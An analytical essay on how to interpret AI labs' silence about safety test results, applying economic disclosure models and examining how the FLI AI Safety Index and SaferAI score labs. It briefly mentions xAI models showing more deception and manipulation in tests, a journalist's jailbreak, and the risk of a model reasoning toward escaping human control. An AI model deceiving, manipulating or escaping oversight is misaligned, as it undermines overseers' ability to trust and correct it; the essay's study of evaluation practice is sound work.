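A seller may be silent because it has nothing to report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, used this possibility to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed the idea in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. If investors cannot tell a manager who knows nothing from one who is hiding something, a manager with bad news can be mistaken for one with no news, and so has a reason to stay silent even if publishing is free.

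To apply this to AI labs, suppose a lab has a test result with probability p. Results are again equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a lab without a result cannot prove that it has none. Labs publish results above some cut-off x and hide those below it. A lab at the cut-off must be indifferent between publishing and hiding its result, so x must equal the result that outsiders assume for a silent lab.

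A fraction 1 − p of all labs have no result, and their models would score 0.5 on average if anyone tested them. A further fraction px have a result and hide it, and their average is x/2. The average across all silent labs is therefore:

x = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + px × x/2] / [(1 − p) + px]

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives a quadratic equation:

px² + 2(1 − p)x − (1 − p) = 0

Its positive solution is:

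x = [√(1 − p) − (1 − p)] / p

Substituting this value into the fractions above gives √(1 − p) for the share of all labs that stay silent and 1 − √(1 − p) for the share of silent labs that tested.

| Labs with a result (p) | Cut-off below which they hide it (x) | Labs that stay silent | Silent labs that tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 0.31 | 45% | 55% |
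| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

If only half of labs test, most silent labs have no result. If nine in ten test, 68% of silent labs have tested and are hiding a result below 0.24. Once more than 75% of labs test, a silent lab is more likely to be hiding a poor result than to have skipped testing. As the share of labs that test approaches 100%, the cut-off below which they hide results approaches zero, and the theory again implies full unravelling.

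A missing report still lowers the estimate that a given lab tested, from 90% to 68% when p is 90%. It also lowers the result one should expect if the lab did test, and this may matter more where testing is common. In this model, a lab with no report probably tested and did badly, so someone who thinks of a missing report only as a sign of skipped tests could be wrongly reassured that the lab "probably tested anyway."

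For the two invented labs, the theoretical model lowers the 80% prior to 55%, between Lab A's 39% and Lab B's 79%. It assumes that a lab has no publishing habits and publishes when doing so helps it, so it is most useful for a lab that is new or has little record. If a lab has published a report with each of its last ten AI models, whether the results were good or bad, its record is a better guide than the theoretical model.

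Jung and Kwon also point to a way to catch a firm that has withheld information. If investors learn bad news from another source, and the firm then releases information showing that things are less bad than they feared, investors can presume the firm had that information all along. In the example with p at 90%, a lab with a result of 0.2 stays silent because outsiders assume 0.24. If a journalist's jailbreak lowers their assumption to 0.1, the lab gains by publishing its 0.2.

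For AI labs, this inference only works if the reply comes faster than the lab could have run the tests. A full set of biology results published within a day of a critical article would be good evidence of earlier testing. The Grok 4 card isn't good evidence of this because it came about six weeks after the complaints, and the lab could have run the tests in that time.

A lab also decides which tests to run, so a poor result may never exist because the lab chose not to look for it. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, study a seller who starts out knowing nothing, can pay for a test, and then chooses what to reveal. They conclude that when sellers choose the information, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. *Test Design*, the published version, describes a doctoral student who submits a paper to a journal before looking for a job.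 If the journal invites her to revise it, she tells employers. An employer who hears nothing cannot know whether the journal rejected the paper or she never sent it.

An AI lab that reports only that its model "did not cross the threshold" is giving a pass/fail result. This is better evidence of testing than silence, but it doesn't show whether the model passed easily or barely, and it leaves out any test the lab avoided.

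### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that requiring anyone who has a test result to publish it can discourage testing. They conclude that when sellers can choose whether to test, a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory.

Under the rule, a lab that tests must publish whatever it finds. A law-abiding lab that stays silent therefore has no result, and outsiders have no reason to assume anything worse than 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1. If the lab tests, its result will also be 0.5 on average, but it has to pay for the tests, so it does better not to test.

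Without the rule, a lab can publish a good result and hide a bad one. If outsiders still assumed 0.5 for a silent lab, a lab that tested would hide its result half the time and get 0.5, and publish it the other half and get 0.75 on average. Its overall average would be 0.625, which is 0.125 more than it would get without testing, so testing would be worthwhile if it cost less than 0.125. Outsiders who realize this become suspicious of silent labs, which makes testing more valuable. If they assumed 0 for every silent lab, a lab would pay up to 0.5 to test.

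Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that might limit its studies of side effects if it had to disclose all the findings. An AI lab has reasons to test that this example leaves out. It may need the results to decide which filters to build, as xAI did with Grok 4's biology scores. A publication rule therefore seems more likely to make a large lab test less thoroughly than to make it stop testing. The lab could, for example, put less effort into elicitation or drop the evaluations most likely to produce alarming headlines.

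The problem comes from requiring labs to publish test results without requiring them to run the tests. If a rule specifies which tests a lab must run, the lab can no longer benefit from not knowing the results, although someone still has to check that it ran the tests well. Matthews and Postlewaite end their paper by discussing whether mandatory testing laws are desirable.

Outsiders also can't assume that a silent lab is obeying the disclosure rule. Dye (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, assumes that firms weigh whether complying is in their interest, even when the law penalizes those caught hiding material information. If the penalty is small or detection is unlikely, a silent lab may well have a result. If enforcement is strong, silence is better evidence that the lab has no result, which makes it less likely that testing was done but doesn't indicate whether the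 model is safe.

The threat of lawsuits can even make silence a good sign. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, model firms that risk litigation for failing to disclose unfavourable information. They find that this risk crowds out favourable disclosures. Investors expect such a firm to reveal bad news, so they don't assume the worst when it says nothing, and the firm has less reason to pay to publicize good news. An AI lab's silence could be read this way only if the lab faced a credible prospect of being sued for hiding a test result.

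### Readers who trust silence too much

All of these theories depend on how readers interpret silence. In the simplest version, readers know that a silent seller is probably hiding something and lower their estimate of it accordingly. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether real people do this. In the experiment, a sender had private information and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then had to act. The researchers also asked participants for their beliefs, which let them distinguish receivers who misjudged what silence meant from those who understood it but still responded wrongly.

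Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts. But the actions and stated beliefs of many receivers showed that they were not skeptical enough about what senders had withheld. The amount that senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were correct on average. Receivers showed this excessive trust when they had no repeated feedback.

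A modest amount of such trust is enough to stop unravelling. Suppose every lab has a result and can publish it for free, but half of all readers treat a silent lab as average, while the other half know exactly which labs hide their results. A lab that cares about its average standing among all readers will then hide any result below one third. If only a fifth of readers are that trusting, labs will still hide any result below one sixth.

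The results of an experiment with a simple game may not apply to the AI industry. A professional evaluator probably thinks harder about a missing report than a laboratory participant does, while an ordinary customer may never notice that it is missing. But the finding about feedback is worrying here, because people judging AI labs get few chances to discover that they have been too generous. Someone who gave DeepSeek the benefit of the doubt in January 2025 had to wait until September for its safety evaluation, and someone who did the same for GPT-4.1 has still not learned whether they were right.

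### How well the theories fit AI labs

Economists wrote these economic models for companies that want buyers or investors to think well of them, and the models fit AI labs imperfectly in several ways. For one, the economic models assume that buyers agree on what counts as good, but a high score on a hacking test may alarm a government and attract a security company. SpaceXAI's first card for Grok 4.5 ranked it first at reproducing known software vulnerabilities. If a lab sees such a score as an advertisement, not publishing one might suggest that its AI model scored poorly rather than that it was dangerous.

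The models also assume that a seller who discloses tells the truth. Verrecchia notes that this is reasonable where auditors can check a firm's statements, but less reasonable for claims about the future. Few results in AI safety reports get anything like a financial audit. Some models allow sellers to be vague without lying. In Verrecchia's example, a manager who expects earnings of exactly $1 per share may claim that they will be "at least" $1. Hendrycks's statement that xAI had run dangerous capability evaluations was vague in this way, since a single thin test would have made it true. Investors in these models protect themselves by assuming the worst that the words allow. A reader who did the same with Hendrycks's statement would assume that xAI ran one thin test and preferred not to publish the result.

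Labs may stay silent for several other reasons, which the models can treat only as a drawback of publishing. It is unclear how often each applies inside AI labs, but these reasons don't all have the same implications for a reader.

A lab can legitimately leave hazardous details out of a report. It has more to leave out when the model's answers are more dangerous, so a lab that is silent for this reason is also more likely to have found something serious. But a lab can report that its model outscored human experts on virology questions without printing the questions or the answers, so hazard alone can explain a short report much more easily than a missing one.

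The legal risk of publishing also grows as the results get worse. A published score can show that a lab exceeded a limit in its own safety framework, as happened with xAI's dishonesty test, and a lawyer might use it against the company. A lab that ran no tests faces a different risk, because its report would have to say so. Both labs have a reason to stay silent, so legal caution does little to help an outsider tell them apart.

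Labs may also worry that publishing one report will create an expectation of more. Dranove and Jin mention a theory that sellers with good quality today may not disclose it because they fear having to disclose again later, when the measurement could be worse. The two invented labs show why this fear is reasonable, since Lab A's regular publishing makes its occasional silence look bad, while Lab B can skip a report and lose almost nothing.

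Short staffing works differently from hazard and legal risk because it can delay a good report as easily as a bad one. In the earlier case, nine labs in ten have a result. If 30% of those labs never write it up because nobody has the time, outsiders cannot tell them from untested labs. That makes it safer for other labs to hide their results, and the cut-off rises from 0.24 to 0.38. Of the silent labs, about 16% did not test, 44% tested but were too busy to publish, and 39% hid a poor result. Short staffing therefore raises the chance that a silent lab tested from 68% to 84%, and lowers the chance that it is hiding a poor result from 68% to 39%.

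Haste differs from these innocent explanations because a lab that is too rushed to write a report may also have been too rushed to run the tests. If the pressure that leaves 30% of results unwritten also cuts the share of labs that test from 90% to 60%, the chance that a silent lab tested falls from 84% to 47%. So when a lab blames a missing report on a hurried launch, the explanation is plausible, but it is also a reason to lower the prior that the lab tested.

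## How the FLI AI Safety Index grades labs that disclose nothing

Scorecards are published comparisons that give labs grades or percentages for safety practice or transparency. Their compilers must decide how to score a lab that has published no safety results, and many readers will see only the final grade. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, publishes one such scorecard. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) shows the grading process in unusual detail because it includes the evidence FLI gave its reviewers alongside the grades.

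FLI published this edition, Summer 2026, in July, and it was still the latest in early October. FLI lists earlier editions from November 2024, July 2025 and December 2025, so the next is probably due around the end of the year.

### From evidence to grade

FLI compared nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. It collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Risk Assessment has six indicators, Current Harms nine and Information Sharing ten. Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, and Governance and Accountability have four each. The Safety Frameworks indicators come from another rating organisation, SaferAI.

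FLI's staff gathered most of the evidence by reading safety reports, research papers, company policies, interviews and news stories, and by collecting scores from benchmarks run by outside groups. On 20 April 2026 they emailed the companies a 35-question survey to fill gaps in what companies publish. They stopped collecting evidence on 3 June and sent it the same day to seven reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager.

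For each domain, the reviewers received a sheet with each company's evidence on every indicator. They gave each company one letter grade for the domain and decided for themselves how much each indicator counted. Not every reviewer graded every domain. FLI averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores for an overall score. It keeps the individual grades confidential.

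The FLI index has no fixed rule for items with no information. Its reviewers do not score single items, so any zero-filling (treating a practice as absent because there is no information about it) is part of their private judgment. One reviewer may take a company's silence about a test as proof that it ran none, while another treats it as weak evidence or ignores it. Outsiders cannot tell which approach a reviewer took.

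The averaging also makes an F harder to interpret. FLI converts letters to numbers on the American scale, where a C- is worth 1.7, a D- 0.7 and an F zero. xAI's overall score of 0.65 earned an F, which implies that FLI rounds down and that an F covers every average below 0.7. A company would therefore get an F if three reviewers gave it an F and two gave it a C-, because the average would be 0.68.

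Mistral's grades show that reviewers disagreed on some of the published Fs. Mistral received an F in five domains and a D- in the sixth. If every reviewer had given it an F in those five, its overall score could not have been higher than about 0.17. FLI reports 0.33, so at least one reviewer must have given it a grade above F in at least one of the five.

### Judging tests by reading documents

Risk Assessment is the domain that deals most directly with testing. The Future of Life Institute says the domain covers how companies identify and assess the risks of their current flagship models, focusing on "implemented assessments, not stated commitments." But FLI takes its evidence for the dangerous capability evaluations indicator from model cards, so the reviewers see only the tests a company chose to write up. The elicitation indicator measures how clearly a company explains its methods, so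 it measures disclosure. Each reviewer combines these and four other indicators into one grade.

Where FLI found nothing in a company's documents, it usually entered "Not Mentioned", which accurately describes the documents. But the reviewers then have to apply a grading scale that describes what the company did. A D means fragmented assessments with weak methods and no external review, and an F means "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled." The scale has no grade for insufficient information, so when a company's column contains only "Not Mentioned" entries, no grade fits better than F.

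Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for Risk Assessment, and Meta a D+. The other five companies did worse, on very different amounts of evidence:

| Company and model | Evidence on dangerous capability evaluations | Evidence on outside testing before release | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Results for biology, chemistry, hacking, deception and manipulation; nothing on AI research | "Not specified in the system card" | D- |
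| Z.ai, GLM-5 | Released the version it had evaluated; no details of the evaluations | None commissioned, according to Z.ai | F |
| DeepSeek, V4 | Not mentioned | No public mention | F |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | Not mentioned | No public mention | F |
| Mistral, Large 3 | Not mentioned | No public mention | F |

FLI looked for evidence of testing in five areas of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming and manipulation. It found none for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral, so their Fs show little more than that they disclosed nothing about these tests. SemiAnalysis found a similar lack of disclosure among Chinese developers, but it too counted publications, so its agreement with FLI does not show that the tests never took place.

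Z.ai received the same grade, although outsiders know somewhat more about the company. FLI recorded that Z.ai released the same version of GLM-5 that had gone through its final round of safety evaluations. If so, Z.ai ran some evaluations, but outsiders don't know what they covered. Z.ai also published a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real software. FLI did not count this as risk assessment.

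Reviewers seem to penalize a company less for silence on one subject when it has published a lot on others. FLI found no mention of manipulation tests for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, yet two reviewers singled out OpenAI for the broadest coverage of risks. When xAI published nothing on automated AI research, a reviewer counted this among the "gaping holes" in its assessment. FLI then advised xAI to add AI research to its evaluations, which presumes that xAI had not already tested for it. If xAI had run such tests and kept the results private, FLI should have advised it to publish them.

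FLI's choice of document may also explain some of the cells where it recorded no disclosure from xAI. It based xAI's entries on the Grok 4.1 card from November 2025, although it took several benchmark scores in another domain from the newer Grok 4.3. By the 3 June cut-off, xAI had also published its Grok 4.20 card, in which it claimed that unnamed outside evaluators had done early testing. Reviewers might have given this claim little credit, but they could have assessed it if FLI had included it instead of recording that xAI had specified nothing.

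### The row on human uplift trials

For Risk Assessment, the Future of Life Institute also looked at whether each of the nine companies had run uplift trials, which usually compare people working with and without a model's help.

Only Anthropic had given a clear answer for its current model. It said its evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 did not include uplift trials, though it had run two for Opus 4.6. In one, PhD-level experts tried to work out a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus.

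The other eight entries are "Not Mentioned", with some history added for two companies. FLI found no mention of a randomized trial by OpenAI since the GPT-5 system card. For Google, it noted a trial by Panoplia Laboratories that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated and helped fund. Panoplia tested whether novices did better at laboratory work in a biological threat scenario with language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, than with the internet alone. The entry on Google's biology assessment of its newer Gemini 3.1 Pro lists preliminary results from this trial.

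However, FLI states in its findings that no company conducts human uplift trials for the flagship models FLI selected. One company said that it ran no trial, and eight said nothing. The finding follows from this evidence only if any company that had run a trial on its flagship would have mentioned it by 3 June.

This is a fairly good assumption for OpenAI and Google, which have publicly discussed earlier trials. It is weaker for companies like Mistral that publish almost nothing about their tests, though they also seem less likely to have paid for a trial. Timing is a problem for every company, because a trial needs participants and laboratory time and may finish long after the model's launch. A company could have been running a trial of its flagship model in June with no results to report yet.

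A finding about all nine companies is also much less certain than a guess about any one of them. Suppose that each of the eight silent companies had a 20% chance of having run a trial, and that a company that ran one would have mentioned it 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a given silent company ran a trial is:

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.07

For each company, "no trial" is about 93% likely to be right. If the companies decide independently, the chance that it is right for all eight is 0.93 to the eighth power, or about 56%. If companies mention 95% of their trials, that chance rises to about 91%. These inputs are invented, but they show how much the finding depends on companies' publishing habits. FLI could have avoided the problem by writing that no company had reported a trial.

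The index's definition of an uplift trial also matters. Google ran a human study of manipulation by Gemini 3.1 Pro and found that the model changed people's beliefs more effectively than a comparison without AI. FLI lists the study under manipulation, not uplift. This seems right, because the study measured the model's influence on participants, whereas an uplift trial measures how much the model helps participants do something harmful.

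FLI worded a similar finding more cautiously. It looked for independent experts who had checked a company's own safety evaluations and recorded "Not Mentioned" for all nine entries. It concluded that "almost no company" obtains a genuinely independent review, which allows for the possibility of an undisclosed one.

### How FLI tries to separate testing from disclosure

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges in the Index's limitations section that poor transparency is difficult to distinguish from "poor strategy and implementation" because companies control what they disclose. It adds that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

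Together, these limitations favor labs that publish. A lab can get credit for a test that nobody has checked, while a lab that runs a better test in private gets none. A lab might therefore raise its grade more by writing up its weak tests than by improving them. FLI may welcome the extra publication, but a reader who takes the grade as a measure of testing will overrate the lab.

For one indicator, FLI interprets silence in the company's favor. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, can remove its safeguards. If a company has published nothing about letting outsiders fine-tune its frontier model or download its weights, FLI assumes that outsiders can do neither. This is reasonable, because a company can hardly offer the public either option without announcing it. Silence about safety tests is much weaker evidence that none were run, since a company can easily run them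 privately.

FLI also uses some evidence that doesn't depend on what companies disclose, including benchmark scores in the Current Harms domain from researchers who test the models themselves. On Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark, which includes jailbreaks and harmful requests, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-max-preview scored 0.98 out of 1, the highest of the eight models with results. Alibaba received a C- for Current Harms and an F for Risk Assessment. The score is useful evidence about how the model behaves, but it doesn't show whether Alibaba tested its models for dangerous capabilities.

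#### The survey

FLI uses the survey to ask companies directly about what they have not published, including six questions on outside testing before release. Z.ai answered that it had commissioned no such testing, which outsiders could previously only have guessed. If that answer is true, it settles the question about outside testers, but it doesn't cover tests that Z.ai ran itself.

Z.ai got no visible reward for answering the survey. It received an F for Risk Assessment, as did DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, which did not reply. In Information Sharing, where replying to the survey is itself an indicator, Z.ai received a D, the same grade as Alibaba and xAI, neither of which had replied. The averages behind these letters may have given Z.ai a little credit, but FLI does not publish them.

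Answering FLI's questions can attract criticism. OpenAI told FLI that its outside testers had finished only after a period of broad internal deployment. FLI criticized this in its findings and recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use. For Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the timing of outside tests is "Not specified", and neither received such a recommendation. OpenAI's practice may well deserve the criticism, but if an unfavourable answer hurts a company more than no answer, companies have a reason to leave the question blank, as the economic theories of disclosure would predict.

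Five of the nine companies answered the survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, so the survey added little about most of the companies whose testing is hardest to judge from public documents.

#### Whistleblowers and Chinese rules

Reviewers interpreted the lack of evidence about whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral differently. Some found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that nobody had reported a case of whistleblowing or retaliation. That could mean that staff have had no concerns to raise, or that they have no safe way to raise them. All three companies received an F for Governance and Accountability, so if the more generous interpretation raised any reviewer's grade, it did not lift the company's overall grade in that category above an F.

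FLI gave reviewers a note on the legal setting in which the Chinese companies operate. It suggests that these companies may make fewer voluntary safety commitments partly because they deal with regulators in other ways, such as through the filings that Chinese law requires. This is a good reason not to treat a public document missing from DeepSeek exactly like one missing from an American lab.

The note helps explain the companies' silence, but it gives much less reason to think that they tested for dangerous capabilities, since it contains no evidence of private tests. According to FLI, no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses frontier AI risks or defines how to assess them. Shenzhen requires an assessment of high-risk AI in advance, but its regulation does not apply to the models from Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba, which are based elsewhere. A draft standard from Shanghai mentions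 biological weapons, deception and self-replication, but requires evaluation only for cyberattacks.

### xAI's fall from fourth to seventh

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that xAI had dropped from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade. A reader could easily conclude that xAI had become less careful about safety in the seven months between editions. The domain grades in the winter edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), allow a closer comparison:

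| Domain | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | D | D- |
| Current Harms | F | F |
| Safety Frameworks | D+ | D |
| Existential Safety | F | F |
| Governance and Accountability | D | F |
| Information Sharing | C | D |
| Overall | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |

xAI's grades dropped most in Governance and Information Sharing. When the letters are converted to numbers, these two domains account for 2.0 of the 2.6 points xAI lost across all six domains, and Risk Assessment accounts for only 0.3. This calculation is rough because each letter covers a range of averages, but it gives little support to the idea that xAI fell mainly because reviewers thought its testing had worsened.

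Even the small drop in Risk Assessment may not reflect a change in testing. xAI's grade for Safety Frameworks fell by the same amount, but reviewers presumably graded the same document both times, since the framework in the summer sheets is dated 20 August 2025, more than three months before the winter edition. Between the two editions, Trager had joined the panel and other companies had updated their frameworks. Reviewers could also change how they weighted the evidence. Any of these could lower a grade by a third of a letter without any change at xAI.

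xAI did disclose less to FLI. As the Future of Life Institute notes, this was the first time since the first edition that xAI had failed to return the survey. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, counted five participants in the winter survey. The summer survey also had five, so at least one other company must have started to reply when xAI stopped.

Not answering FLI's survey could have lowered xAI's grades in Information Sharing and Governance, the two domains where it lost most. Replying to the survey is one of the ten indicators for Information Sharing. Sixteen of the survey questions cover whistleblowing, which is part of Governance. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, so a company with an unpublished policy can show it to reviewers mainly through the survey. FLI also saw "no evidence of a meaningful safety team"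 at xAI, but outsiders are likely to see little evidence of a safety team at any company that stops answering questions, whether or not it has one.

Some of the decline may have come from what xAI did. Its sale to SpaceX could have counted against it on company structure, one of the Governance indicators. xAI's own results showed more deception and manipulation in Grok 4.1 than in Grok 4. In January, people used Grok to make sexualized images of others. FLI cites researchers who estimated that it produced about 3 million of these images in under two weeks, including around 23,000 of children.

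The image scandal is strong evidence of poor safeguards, and it has nothing to do with how much xAI publishes. But it counts under Current Harms, where xAI already had an F, so that grade could not fall further. The average score behind the grade may have dropped and pulled down the overall score. FLI had also added two indicators to this domain since the winter, on major safety incidents and military use, which makes it harder to compare the results directly.

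xAI's drop in rank looks larger than its drop in score. In the winter edition, the companies in fourth to eighth place were within 0.19 points of one another, so a small loss could move a company down several places. Meta then rose to 1.32, which would have put it ahead of xAI even if xAI had kept its score of 1.17. DeepSeek lost 0.55 points, slightly more than xAI's 0.52, but fell only one place.

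Both disclosure and practice probably contributed to xAI's fall, but the evidence that it disclosed less is firmer than the evidence that it tested less. Reviewers had also criticized xAI for having no data on AI research tasks, and the Grok 4.5 card, published after FLI's cut-off, includes results on them. If xAI's Risk Assessment grade rises in the next edition, readers will not be able to tell from the grade alone whether the company started running these tests or only started publishing the results.

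## How SaferAI and other scorecards treat missing information

SaferAI, the French non-profit whose indicators FLI uses for its Safety Frameworks domain, avoids part of FLI's difficulty by rating only what labs promise in their published safety frameworks. It does not look for safety reports, so a missing one cannot lower a lab's score. The score is therefore easier to interpret than an FLI grade, but it gives less information about testing.

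### How a framework gets its percentage

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, applied SaferAI's method to twelve frameworks. They scored each against 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- risk identification, or how the lab finds and describes possible dangers;
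- risk analysis and evaluation, or how much risk it will accept and which measurements would show that a model exceeds it;
- risk treatment, which covers safeguards and continued monitoring;
- risk governance, or who makes the decisions and who checks them.

SaferAI scores each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A criterion gets 0% if the lab's framework does not mention it, 10% for a bare acknowledgement and 50% for a structured approach with important gaps. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the lab "may consider" something. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more reviewed it. SaferAI publishes the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check why a criterion got a zero, which they cannot do with FLI's confidential grades.

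SaferAI's descriptions of its scale go beyond what its method can establish. The entry for 0% adds that there is no evidence the lab has considered the matter, although SaferAI has looked for evidence only in the framework. The entry for 90% describes an implementation that "appears complete, robust, and mature", but nobody can judge implementation from a list of promises. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) accordingly told readers that 100% means a company has implemented its measures in an exemplary way.

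Google DeepMind's score for covering known risks shows how SaferAI turns a framework's text into a number. SaferAI looks for four areas of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and AI systems that do AI research. Stelling and colleagues found that only Google's framework covered all four. The framework also dealt separately with instrumental reasoning, a model's ability to work out steps that could help it escape human control.

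The paper gives Google 43% here, which must be an average because it is not a value on the scale. A July table from the Future of Life Institute (2025), with nearly identical criteria, weights coverage of the known risks and justification of any exclusions equally. According to the paper, Google scored at most 10% on justification. If the weights have not changed, the only scores that fit are 75% for coverage and 10% for justification, which average 42.5%.

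In the July table, known risks make up 40% of the risk identification score, which is itself a quarter of the total. Google's 75% for coverage is therefore worth:

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.0375

That is 3.75 of the 20 percentage points in Google's overall score. In the July table, Google had only 25% for coverage. It probably gained the rest by adding risks such as manipulation to its framework. Google would have gained the same amount whether or not it had tested any model for manipulation.

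A lab can also get almost no credit for explaining an omission. Cohere states in its framework that it excludes radiological and nuclear risks and self-replication, and argues that research on how likely these are is still immature. SaferAI gave Cohere 10% or less for justifying exclusions, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored higher than 10%. That score barely distinguishes Cohere from a lab that never mentions these risks. SaferAI may be right that Cohere's reasons are thin, but readers of the framework at least know what the company left out.

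### The scores and how they have changed

All twelve frameworks scored badly against SaferAI's standard:

| Lab | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
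| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

The standard is deliberately ambitious. A framework that combined the best provision any lab had written for each criterion would still score only 51%. The median overall score of 18% therefore doesn't mean that a lab does 18% of what it should. The third-place score of G42, an Emirati company, also calls for caution because SaferAI helped write the company's framework, as disclosed in the paper.

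Earlier SaferAI ratings are hard to compare with these. The first edition, from October 2024, covered all of a company's public documents, including system cards and research papers, and scored companies out of 5. SaferAI described it in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* as a rating of how well developers had implemented risk management. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.2. Chow reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* that xAI got 0 because it had published almost nothing on the subject.

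That zero was zero-filling. SaferAI was trying to rate what xAI did, had almost no information, and gave xAI the score that a company with no risk management would have earned. By July 2025, SaferAI had switched to rating frameworks alone, on a percentage scale. A zero on a criterion now correctly describes the framework, whatever the company does in private.

Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for the switch. A framework is a continuing commitment, while a model card may describe something the lab did only once. Some labs also publish far more than others, which could favor larger labs. Finally, model cards vary so much in detail, even within one company, that they are hard to score consistently.

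These are good reasons if the aim is to compare promises. But the cards that SaferAI set aside contain most of the public evidence about what labs have tested.

Anthropic's score fell from 2.2 out of 5, equivalent to 44%, to 35% in July 2025. SaferAI had changed both the criteria and the evidence, so the drop doesn't show that Anthropic became less careful. xAI's score rose from 0 to 18% over the same period, even though SaferAI released the July ratings about a week after xAI had launched Grok 4 without a safety report. Anyone who saw only the rating could have thought that xAI was becoming more open.

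Labs also revise their frameworks faster than SaferAI can publish papers about them. Anthropic's 34% score applies to version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five later versions, from 3.0 in February 2026 to 3.4 in July. FLI has criticized version 3.0 for weakening Anthropic's commitment to pause development, so the current policy might score quite differently.

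### What a SaferAI score shows about testing

SaferAI gives a lab credit for promising in its framework to test its models, but the framework cannot show whether the lab kept that promise for a given model. Stelling and colleagues mention Grok 4 as an example, which xAI released without a model card after committing in its framework to share evaluation results. They also observe that xAI set specific capability thresholds in its draft framework and removed them from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4's results on cyberattack evaluations exceeded the draft thresholds.

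The score can also miss work a lab has done. xAI's 5% for risk treatment is the lowest of the twelve, but SaferAI did not consult the Grok 4 card, where xAI describes its biology filters. Anthropic has 0% for identifying unknown risks in FLI's July 2025 table, although it described open-ended red-teaming, a search for dangers nobody has listed in advance, in a 2022 research paper. SaferAI is unsure whether a lab should get credit for such a practice if the lab's current framework omits it, since the lab may have stopped.

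Internal audit may be another case. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors in managing AI risk. A company whose auditors review its model evaluations every quarter could still get 0% if its framework never mentions them, while a company that promises such audits could earn a high score without ever carrying them out.

SaferAI acknowledges that a lab with strong private practices might score below one with weaker practices but better documents, and that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without an independent audit. It defends the criteria by arguing that labs should publish these commitments anyway. That is a reasonable defence of using a low score to criticise a lab's framework, but it does not support the claim that the lab skipped its tests.

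The score might still help someone choose a prior for the calculation with Bayes' rule. A lab that has committed to a schedule of dangerous capability evaluations has probably thought about who will run them, and it risks embarrassment if it runs none. That commitment is more useful for choosing a prior than the total score, which also depends on matters such as board oversight. A lab that scores 16% overall but has a clear testing schedule may be more likely to test than a lab that scores 24% and has a vague one.

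#### Labs with no framework

SaferAI leaves out labs that have not published a framework. The paper names six that had promised one at the Seoul summit but had not published it: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. It also mentions Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

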